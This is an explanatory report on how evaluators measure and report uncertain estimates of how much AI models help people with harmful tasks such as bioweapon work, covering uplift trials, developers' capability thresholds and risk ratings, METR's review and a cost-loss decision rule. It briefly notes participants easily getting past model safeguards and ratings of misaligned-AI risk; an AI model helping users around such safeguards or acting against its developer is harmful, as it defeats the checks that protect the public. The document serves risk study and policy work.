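# Reporting uncertain estimates of how much an AI model helps with harmful tasks

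## What does an uplift estimate say, and who has to act on it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods, write software and work through long technical problems. Nearly everyone who asks for such help has an innocent reason, but a few people may not. Developers (the organisations that train the models) therefore commonly test a new model before release to see how far it would help someone carry out a harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network or producing a dangerous biological agent. The evaluator, who runs the test and reports the result, may work for the developer, for a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), or independently. The result goes to the deployer, whoever decides to make the model available to some group of users, which is often the developer.

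An uplift estimate is always uncertain because trials are small, participants are not attackers, and models change within months. Evaluators can report the uncertainty as a probability, or they can replace the estimate with a label such as "High", "Critical" or "very low risk". Which they should do depends partly on statistics and partly on who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and deployers have very different things to lose.

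### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the difference between a person's chance of completing a task with the model and their baseline chance without it, for example with only a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The comparison matters because a model can produce alarming text that is also available in libraries. To measure uplift directly, evaluators use randomised controlled trials, as in medicine. They give two groups the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, let only one group use the model, and compare how many succeed.

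Some organizations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses: researchers at the policy institute RAND have counted any gain in human performance as uplift, AISI has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Two documents can therefore both report "uplift" without their results being comparable.

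The baseline also changes over time. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so a measured gain is "always relative to something". Another worried about a "boiling frog" problem. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag between downloadable models and the leading closed ones at four to eight months, so comparing each new model with the best downloadable one would show a modest gain each time, even as the gain over a person with a search engine kept growing. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a deployer needs to know which one an estimate uses.

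### Differences, ratios and odds

Suppose a model raises the success rate on one task from 1% to 2% and on another from 30% to 60%. As a ratio, the uplift is 2 for both tasks, but as a difference, it is 1 percentage point for the first and 30 for the second. If a thousand people tried each task, the model would add 10 successes on the first and 300 on the second.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure because it has no units, so evaluators can compare tasks that are scored in different ways. They acknowledge that the ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model, and propose treating that case as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, an infinite ratio can also arise by chance. If the true success rate without the model is 2%, a control group of 76 people will have no successes about one time in five, and a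 single success in the other group then makes the ratio infinite.

Many published figures compare odds rather than success rates. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer and described those with AI as 4.16 times more accurate. That number is an odds ratio; accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, which the news site Transformer, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, reported as "almost five times more likely". How accurate that wording is depends on the success rate without AI. If that rate is 5%,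 odds 4.7 times as high mean a success rate of about 20% with AI, a fourfold rise. If it is 40%, the rate with AI is about 76%, less than double. Anyone who has both success rates can calculate the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio.

### From a test score to real harm

People discussing dangerous capabilities often fail to distinguish between a model's test score, its uplift on one task, the probability that this uplift is large, and the probability that someone is harmed. These can be very different for the same model.

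A test score is the share of questions or exercises that a model gets right. Models score high in biology. By 2025, a leading model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions. But these scores don't measure how well a person does with the model's help. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, apparently because the novices did not get the best out of the models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, concluded that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative, though recent models have gained most on the difficult tasks that seem closest to real risks. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio, which maintains the virology test, calls it "an open question" how scores translate into changes in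 real-world risk.

Uplift on a task measures how much a model helps people do it, and it can differ greatly from a test score. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 novices in a real laboratory, with tasks that together modelled a more worrying piece of work. Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Models of roughly the same generation had more than tripled novices' accuracy on tasks done at a computer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell good answers from bad ones, and that hands-on skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

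It is unclear how much this should reassure anyone. The trial tested beginners using mid-2025 models on one set of tasks, and an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, noted that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

The trial had so few successes that the true uplift is also very uncertain. An exceedance probability expresses this uncertainty as the probability that uplift is at least a stated size. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the ratio is above 1, meaning that AI helps at all, at 85.5%. The probability that it is above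 2.62, the upper end of the interval, is only about 2.5%. Either probability could be quoted from the same analysis, and they would give readers opposite impressions, so an exceedance probability is meaningless unless the size is stated with it.

An estimate is also only as good as its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an evaluator gives many events a 36% probability, about 36 in every 100 of them should happen. People are often badly calibrated. When participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they were 100% sure of an answer, they averaged about 45% accuracy with AI and 35% without.

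Uplift leads to harm only if someone wants to cause harm, tries to, gets past safeguards and police work, and succeeds at every later stage. (A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder, such as a refusal, a filter or a check on who may use the model.) *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives rough estimates for these steps for attacks by lone individuals. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory part by 10 percentage points and also helps with planning. The estimated yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody adds new protections. The 90% range around the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, a factor of almost ninety.

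Harm need not grow in proportion to uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked experts and people with strong forecasting records to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the risk they saw outside it. Nobody can check these judgements against past events, but they at least treat uplift and harm as separate quantities.

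How much a model's help matters also depends on who the user is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, training and equipment. The same model may add many rungs for a novice who still cannot reach the top, but only one for a skilled team that needed just that rung to get there.

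### Who deploys a model

A developer that runs a public chatbot serves almost anyone with an account, but it can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model quickly. A cloud host rents out models, often other companies', to customers who build their own products on them, and it may know little about the people who use those products. A firm that serves vetted laboratories relies on managed access, which EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) describes as mechanisms that let developers control who can use a tool and how. A publisher of downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gives up nearly all control, because users run the model on their own machines and can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

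So these deployers have different stakes, meaning what they or others would lose from misuse and from a restriction. They may also be offering something different from what the evaluator tested. Hong and colleagues gave their participants models with the safety filters switched off, which is close to what a determined user can get from downloadable weights and further from what a filtered public service provides. It is unclear how much further, because 89.6% of the participants with AI in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards on the models they used.

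Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that require stronger safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast these with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself. American aviation rules, for instance, allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better founded, but too hard to evaluate reliably to be the only basis for decisions about AI. A threshold probability, unlike either of these, is specific to each deployer. It is the probability of dangerous uplift above which that deployer does better to restrict the model, and two deployers can have different ones without either making a mistake.

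Labels usually indicate whether a model is above or below a threshold, and the threshold itself may be vague. In its framework, one developer sets the threshold at "material uplift" towards a weapon of mass destruction and promises trials to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the framework never specifies how much uplift is material.

### An example

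In an invented trial, similar to the real one in size and low success rates, an evaluator gives a stand-in task to 100 people without the model and 100 people with it. Three succeed without the model and five succeed with it. The observed uplift is 2 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.7. The evaluator considers a doubling of the success rate dangerous. They estimate a 0.36 probability that the model at least doubles success, based on the trial counts and an assumption about what was plausible beforehand.

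Three deployers are waiting for the result. Deployer A serves vetted laboratories. Deployer B runs a consumer service open to anyone. Deployer C would publish the weights, which it could never take back.

Several labels would fit the trial. The difference between three successes and five is not significant on a standard test, so "no significant uplift" and "dangerous uplift cannot be ruled out" would both be accurate. With identical data, a cautious evaluator might choose "High" and a relaxed one "low risk". If A's threshold probability is above 0.36 and C's is below it, the same estimate gives A a reason to go ahead and C a reason to hold back, so no single label like "High" or "low risk" will suit them both. The evaluator has to decide whether to send them 0.36 or a label.

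## How do developers report uplift now?

Developers mostly report uplift with labels of a word or two rather than probabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each publish a safety framework built around capability thresholds. Before releasing a model, they test it, decide whether to treat it as having crossed a threshold, and publish the decision with many of the results, usually in a long document called a system card. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which rate the danger that remains once its safeguards are in place.

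### Capability thresholds

All three frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for them. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The second concerns novel weapons and well-funded teams. OpenAI drew nearly the same distinction in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, calling the thresholds "High" and "Critical". A "High" model gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, and a "Critical" one enables experts to develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a "High" model, and also during development for a "Critical" one.

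Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the level for these weapons covered help to people with low to medium resources, which made it closer to OpenAI's "High" threshold than to OpenAI's "Critical" one. None of the three companies gave a number for how much help counts as significant or meaningful.

Some definitions fix the baseline to a year. OpenAI's "High" threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases from one model to the next go unnoticed as they add up. But it makes uplift harder to measure, because a control group in 2026 can't use the internet as it was in 2021.

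Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lean towards caution when they cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It could not make that case for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it released the model under "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3), a stronger set of safeguards that includes filters on dangerous exchanges and better protection of the weights. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies it more closely before deciding whether it has reached the capability level.

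The labels "High" and "ASL-3" often mean that the developer could not rule out dangerous uplift, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely. If one evaluator put the probability at 0.36 and another at 0.05, both would report the same label because neither could rule it out.

A developer can also give users very different access under the same label and the same estimate of what a model can do. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), one large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the ASL-3 filters, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions.

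### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic originally planned to add safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, and hoped to use the evidence of the crossing to persuade other developers and governments to act. In a post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that this had mostly not worked. Models had clearly approached thresholds, but nobody could show that they had passed them.

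The company gave biology as its example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the results are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial had not resolved this, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but acknowledged that its own doubts left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same. The ASL-3 label did not strengthen that case, because other developers and governments could not tell from it whether Anthropic had acted at a probability of 5% or 60%.

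The February Risk Report describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other group had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the plans written with Claude Opus 4 an average score of 63%, plus or minus 13 points, compared with 25% for the control group. The ratio was 2.53, below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio was 1.70.

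The trial scored written plans. Everyone who used Claude Opus 4 still made critical errors, so the trial found no uplift in completing the task.

The threshold also falls within the margin of error. A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to an average mark of 70%, and the range runs from 50% to 76%. Anthropic does not define the 13 points in its table of results, and the probability that the true ratio reaches the threshold depends on what they represent. Assuming that the control group's true average is exactly 25% and that the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the true ratio is at least 2.8 is about 15% if the 13 points mark a 95% interval and about 30% if they are one standard error. Reporting either probability would have given readers a better idea of how close the result was to the threshold than "2.53×" does.

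Other evidence suggested greater uplift. After three days of conversations with the model, Deloitte's specialists judged that it substantially increased the risk at some stages, although its remaining errors would stop many people. Later Claude models scored above the ASL-3 threshold on a set of virology tasks. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February 2026, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3. It concluded that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the known-weapons threshold.

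The wording has since become firmer. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the threshold as "likely crossed". According to gentic.news, Anthropic then judged that Claude Mythos 5 had met the threshold.

### Ratings of the remaining risk

Between February and April, Anthropic changed its assessment of the known-weapons threshold from "potentially" met to "likely crossed", but kept its rating of the risk at "very low but not negligible". The rating could stay the same because it covers the risk that remains after filters, vetting and security are applied. That makes it of little use to a deployer without those safeguards. Deployer C in the invented example, who would publish the weights, would need an estimate for the unprotected model.

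Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Two commentaries, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describe how the ratings changed.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
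| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low in the summary, low in the text | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (revised to low in August) | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Low |

For known weapons, Anthropic was now acting as if its models had met the capability threshold, though it still described the actual risk as substantially uncertain.

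The misalignment rating covers the risk that an AI system does serious harm by acting in ways its developer would object to. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain after a series of cybersecurity incidents. Greater uncertainty can be a sound reason to raise a risk estimate. If someone is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and then comes to think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100, their overall estimate should rise to about 1 in 900.

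But someone who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic found new signs of danger or lost confidence in its old evidence. The first would call for stronger safeguards, the second for better tests. Mowshowitz also pointed out that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so the conclusion was bound to be "kind of vibey". He was inclined to say "medium" himself, but without definitions, nobody can tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the probability or only about the word.

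The known-weapons rating changed for another reason. Anthropic discovered that for eleven months, starting in May 2025, its biological filters had not been running on traffic from contractors who gave feedback on its models. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic thought the direct risk was low, and worried more that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. It retroactively raised the February rating from "very low" to "low". The models were no more capable than Anthropic had believed in February, so readers who saw only the rating could not have learned anything about uplift from the change.

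The words "low" and "very low" are also easy to mix up. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. The February Risk Report has a similar mismatch for automated research. Readers who noticed either mismatch had no definition they could use to work out which word was right.

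### A threshold that moved

When a developer rewrites a threshold, "not crossed" means something different. In February, a model would have crossed Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not. In one trial, experts with PhDs worked out a difficult virology protocol and made an average of 5.6 critical errors. An average of 1.8 would have been enough for Anthropic to rule the capability out. Anthropic did not report an interval for the 5.6 average.

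On 26 May 2026 Anthropic replaced this wording. A model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to novel weapons. It would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes to manage everything from design to use without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, as the team would otherwise need to do.

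Replacing such a specialist is much harder than giving significant help, so Anthropic raised the threshold in that respect. But it lowered the scale of harm required, because harm on the scale of COVID-19 now counts and the old wording required far more. Anthropic said it made the change because the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about. Mowshowitz thinks substitution is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. The new wording gives evaluators something more definite to test. It also means that Anthropic used different criteria to place one model below the threshold in February and another below it in June.

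Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not meet the new threshold, but added protections for novel weapons anyway. It reached the same finding for Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside group, MCNAIR, reviewed the public evidence for that finding and noted that it depends mostly on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Readers can't tell this from a report that says only "not crossed". gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make developers more likely to report "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels to address this.

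### What sixteen members of staff were asked

The most detailed outside criticism of one of these ratings is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It covers the risk that AI systems take over research, especially AI research, and speed it up uncontrollably. METR did not review the weapons sections, but any of these reports could turn people's beliefs into a rating the way Anthropic did.

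Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so, as METR observed, the replies were compatible with any probability from 0 to 50%. Anthropic used these replies as its main support for a rating of "very low".

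Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, so the correct count was 15 below 50% and one missing. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

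METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It considered the follow-ups, the small sample and some leading wording to be minor issues. Respondents were told that the survey was a main input on ruling the capability in or out, and the key table asked them about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered the coarse answers a significant issue, and also calibration, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers, so even a perfect survey on replacement would have missed part of the danger.

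METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write down any percentage. Either change would have taken almost no effort and given Anthropic sixteen probabilities to publish.

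### Where developers do give numbers

Anthropic does publish some probabilities. Mowshowitz reports that its August Risk Report divides the danger from novel weapons into steps. The report gives each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and the high ends give 1 in 500. The overall figures, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher at both ends, which is what ten such actors would produce.

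Mowshowitz thinks these numbers are too low, especially the chance of use, given the history of accidents. He also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, which is what a deployer most needs to know. Because Anthropic published the steps, he could say which he disputed, and anyone who agrees with him can redo the multiplication with other numbers. He adds that 2% per decade, the top of the range, would already make this an extremely important risk to contain, though few people would guess that from the word "low".

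An earlier Anthropic forecast is even more useful, because events could prove it wrong. The company predicted that highly effective, publicly known ways around its filters would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. In February 2026 it reported that it knew of none in at least the previous six months. The forecast concerns safeguards rather than uplift, but it shows that a developer can publish a probability and later check it against what happened.

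Developers sometimes leave out the numbers. Anthropic's February report cites Righetti's work on lone attackers only for the statement that AI "could materially increase the likelihood" of attacks. Anthropic warned that a great deal of uncertainty remained, but readers had to follow a footnote to learn that anyone had estimated the size of the increase. By contrast, the researchers who ran the eight-week laboratory trial published both an interval for the uplift and the probability that there was any.

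### Why developers use labels

Developers eventually have to turn an estimate into a decision about whether to run a filter, and tying a label to a threshold forces that decision. Anthropic describes its thresholds as a "forcing function" because they made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which led a large organisation to take them seriously. The company built better filters to comply with ASL-3. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is Anthropic's account of its own policy, but the filters exist, and a probability of 0.36 with no rule attached might not have led anyone to build them.

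Labels also let a developer commit itself before it knows what the commitment will require. Once a model is finished and competitors are about to release theirs, the people who want to launch it will find reasons why the risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz argues for honouring thresholds even when they seem not to fit the case, because developers in a hurry should expect to rationalise. A probability alone offers little protection, since a team under pressure can lower an estimate from 12% to 9% without anyone noticing.

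How well this works depends on whether the threshold stays fixed. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold, or work around it, if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February, rewording the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. It now describes many of its plans as public goals rather than hard commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not keep. That is reasonable, but the label loses much of its value if the company can revise its promise every few weeks.

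Labels are also quick to read. The August Risk Report is 186 pages long. A cloud host deciding which of many models to offer, or an official with an hour to prepare for a meeting, will not read it, but either can see at once from "ASL-3" which set of safeguards the developer thought necessary. Evaluators can also use a label when their evidence cannot support a precise figure. If a specialist has no idea whether a probability is nearer 2% or 20%, writing "8%" may mislead people more than writing "we cannot rule it out".

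Developers could keep most of these advantages and still publish a probability. Anthropic could commit in advance to ASL-3 safeguards whenever it estimates a greater than, say, 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and publish each estimate. Its cautious approach already works somewhat like this, but without a stated cutoff. Staff must decide how sure they need to be to rule out a capability, and nobody outside the company knows how sure that is. A cloud host or publisher of weights that relies on Anthropic's label also relies on that unstated level of certainty, even if its own stakes would justify a very different one.

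## Why would two deployers draw the line in different places?

A builder about to pour concrete and a farmer worried about frost can read the same weather forecast and reasonably act on it differently, because they would lose different amounts in bad weather and pay different amounts to protect against it. Meteorologists worked out a simple rule for when each should act. The same rule explains why Deployers A, B and C can agree on a 0.36 probability of dangerous uplift and still make different choices.

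### The cost-loss rule

Suppose someone can pay a cost C to protect against an event. If they do not pay and the event happens, they suffer a loss L. Paying costs C whatever happens. Not paying costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, or p × L on average. Paying is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as

p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the threshold probability. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth buying once the event is more than 10% likely.

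Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, credits the rule in this form to Thompson in 1950. Ångström and Bilham had both published similar reasoning for forecasts without probabilities in 1922. Gringorten derived an equivalent model in 1950 to show why forecasters and decision-makers should have separate jobs, and how probabilities make that separation possible.

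For a deployer, the event is dangerous uplift, which in the invented example means the model at least doubles success. C measures the downsides of a restriction, such as lost sales and researchers who cannot get help with legitimate work. L is the loss the restriction averts if the uplift is real, averaged over everything that might follow. Because that average includes cases in which nobody attacks, L can be far smaller than the damage from one successful attack.

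Suppose that restricting the model costs each deployer 4 units, and that it averts the whole loss. (The letter C in the formula has nothing to do with Deployer C.)

| Deployer | Loss averted | Threshold probability | Expected loss if open, at p = 0.36 | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vetted laboratories | 10 | 0.40 | 3.6 | Stay open |
| B, public service | 40 | 0.10 | 14.4 | Restrict |
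| C, downloadable weights | 400 | 0.01 | 144 | Restrict |

The less control a deployer keeps over its users and its model, the more it stands to lose.

Nobody can measure these losses precisely, but a deployer may not need to. At p = 0.36, restricting is right for any loss above about 11 units. Deployer B would still be right to restrict if its true loss were a third of its estimate, and so would Deployer C if its true loss were a thirtieth. Deployer A's loss of 10 is so close to 11 that a small error would change the answer, but a mistake would then matter little because the two choices have nearly the same expected loss. Righetti's wide range for lone attackers suggests that larger errors are quite possible.

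The probability at which it makes sense to act is often low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists cost-loss ratios that researchers have estimated for users of weather forecasts: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All of these users should take precautions even when the probability of bad weather is well below 50%. A deployer with a similar ratio would need a stronger reason to release a model than that it is probably not dangerous.

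The rule also assumes that the user cares only about average costs. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, notes that an operator with little capital may want to protect more often, to avoid a run of losses it could not survive. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. A user who dreads large losses then has a threshold below C/L.

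### Partial safeguards and ladders of measures

Most safeguards avert only part of the loss, so Richardson's version of the rule divides the cost by the part averted. If a filter costs 4 and averts a quarter of B's loss, or 10, the threshold is 4/10 = 0.40, and B should leave the filter off at p = 0.36. The same filter would avert at most 2.5 of A's loss, which is less than its cost, so A should leave it off even if dangerous uplift were certain.

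How much harm a restriction averts also depends on what else is available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release model weights, ties the security value of a restriction to how long it delays each kind of actor. If someone else publishes a similar model, the delay may shrink to almost nothing, and so may L, even though the deployer's own model has not changed. The study recommends that anyone deciding on a release write down what would make them reconsider, such as new foreign weights or evidence that users are removing the safeguards.

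Deployers can usually choose among several measures. They should move to a stricter one when p is greater than the extra cost divided by the extra loss it averts. Suppose a filter costs 1 and averts 60% of the loss, while full restriction still costs 4 and averts all of it. B should add the filter above 1/24, or about 0.04, and restrict fully above 3/16, or about 0.19. For A, these thresholds are about 0.17 and 0.75. At 0.36, A should add the filter, because its expected total is 2.44 with the filter and 3.6 without. Staying open was the right choice for A only when full restriction was the sole alternative. The threshold probability therefore depends on both the deployer and the measure, and a cheaper filter would change it.

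*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds a ladder of this kind for cyberattacks. It multiplies the expected harm from a model by an exposure factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for access limited to trusted users or staff, and can be higher for downloadable weights. If Deployer B has a factor of 1, Deployer A has a factor of 0.25 and Deployer C has a factor of 10.

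Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, the added harm stays below $1 billion a year only if access controls cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They chose the exposure factors for illustration and do not claim that any existing vetting scheme achieves such a reduction. Their model still shows what an auditor would have to measure, including how often vetting lets the wrong person in and how often users get around monitoring.

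### Losses that grow with uplift

So far, we have assumed that the deployers lose nothing if uplift is below a doubling and a fixed amount if it is above. But a tenfold uplift would probably be much worse than a twofold one, and a single probability of exceeding a doubling doesn't reflect that difference.

Suppose B would lose 10 if the model multiplies success by between two and five, and 280 if it multiplies success by five or more. The evaluator reports exceedance probabilities of 0.36 for at least a doubling and 0.04 for at least a fivefold increase. Every case of at least a doubling costs B 10, and the fivefold cases cost another 270, so B's expected loss is 10 × 0.36 + 270 × 0.04 = 3.6 + 10.8 = 14.4. This matches the earlier figure because B's average loss across all cases of at least a doubling is 40. But three quarters of the expected loss now comes from the additional 270 in the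 fivefold cases, which have a probability of only 4%.

Now suppose a second model also has a 0.36 probability of at least a doubling, but only a 0.001 probability of a fivefold increase. B's expected loss from leaving this model open is 3.6 + 0.27 = 3.87, which is less than the loss of 4 from restricting it. B should therefore restrict the original model and leave the second one open, but it could not have known this from the 0.36 probability alone.

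In general, a deployer needs an exceedance probability for each size at which its loss jumps. It multiplies each jump by its exceedance probability and adds up the results. If the loss rises smoothly, a few well-spaced sizes give a good approximation.

### What a label costs

Suppose the evaluator in the simple example, with fixed losses and one restriction, publishes only a label. The deployers know from past reports the average probability of dangerous uplift for models with that label, and they act on that average. The table gives each deployer's true expected loss when p is 0.36.

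| Report | Probability they act on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0.36" | 0.36 | Open, 3.6 | Restrict, 4 | Restrict, 4 |
| "Not High", where "High" means at least 0.5 | 0.05 | Open, 3.6 | Open, 14.4 | Restrict, 4 |
| "High", where "High" means at least 0.1 | 0.6 | Restrict, 4 | Restrict, 4 | Restrict, 4 |

With the cut-off at 0.5, B stays open and expects to lose 14.4 instead of 4, while the others still choose correctly. With the cut-off at 0.1, A restricts and loses 4 instead of an expected 3.6. The first error adds 10.4 to the expected loss and the second adds only 0.4, which favours a low cut-off in this case. With a different mix of deployers, unnecessary restrictions could add up to a larger loss than failures to restrict.

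Deployer C chooses correctly after "not High" only because it knows that models with that label have averaged 0.05. If it took the label as permission to publish, it would expect to lose 144. To prevent that mistake, the evaluator would have to publish the average for each label, which is also a probability but a less precise one.

Four labels, with cut-offs at 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40, would serve these three deployers as well as the probability does. But the evaluator would have to know every deployer's thresholds and redefine the labels whenever a threshold changed. With the filter from the earlier example, A and B alone would need cut-offs at about 0.04, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.75.

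Over many decisions, a badly placed cut-off can be worse than no forecast. Wilks invented perfectly calibrated forecasts for an event that happens 30% of the time, and compared giving users the probabilities with giving them simple warnings issued at 30% or at 50%. The table uses these forecasts to calculate the average cost per decision as a percentage of the loss. Users with no forecast either always protect or never protect, whichever is cheaper.

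| Cost-loss ratio | No forecast | Warnings at 30% | Warnings at 50% | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.30 | 30.0 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| 0.50 | 30.0 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
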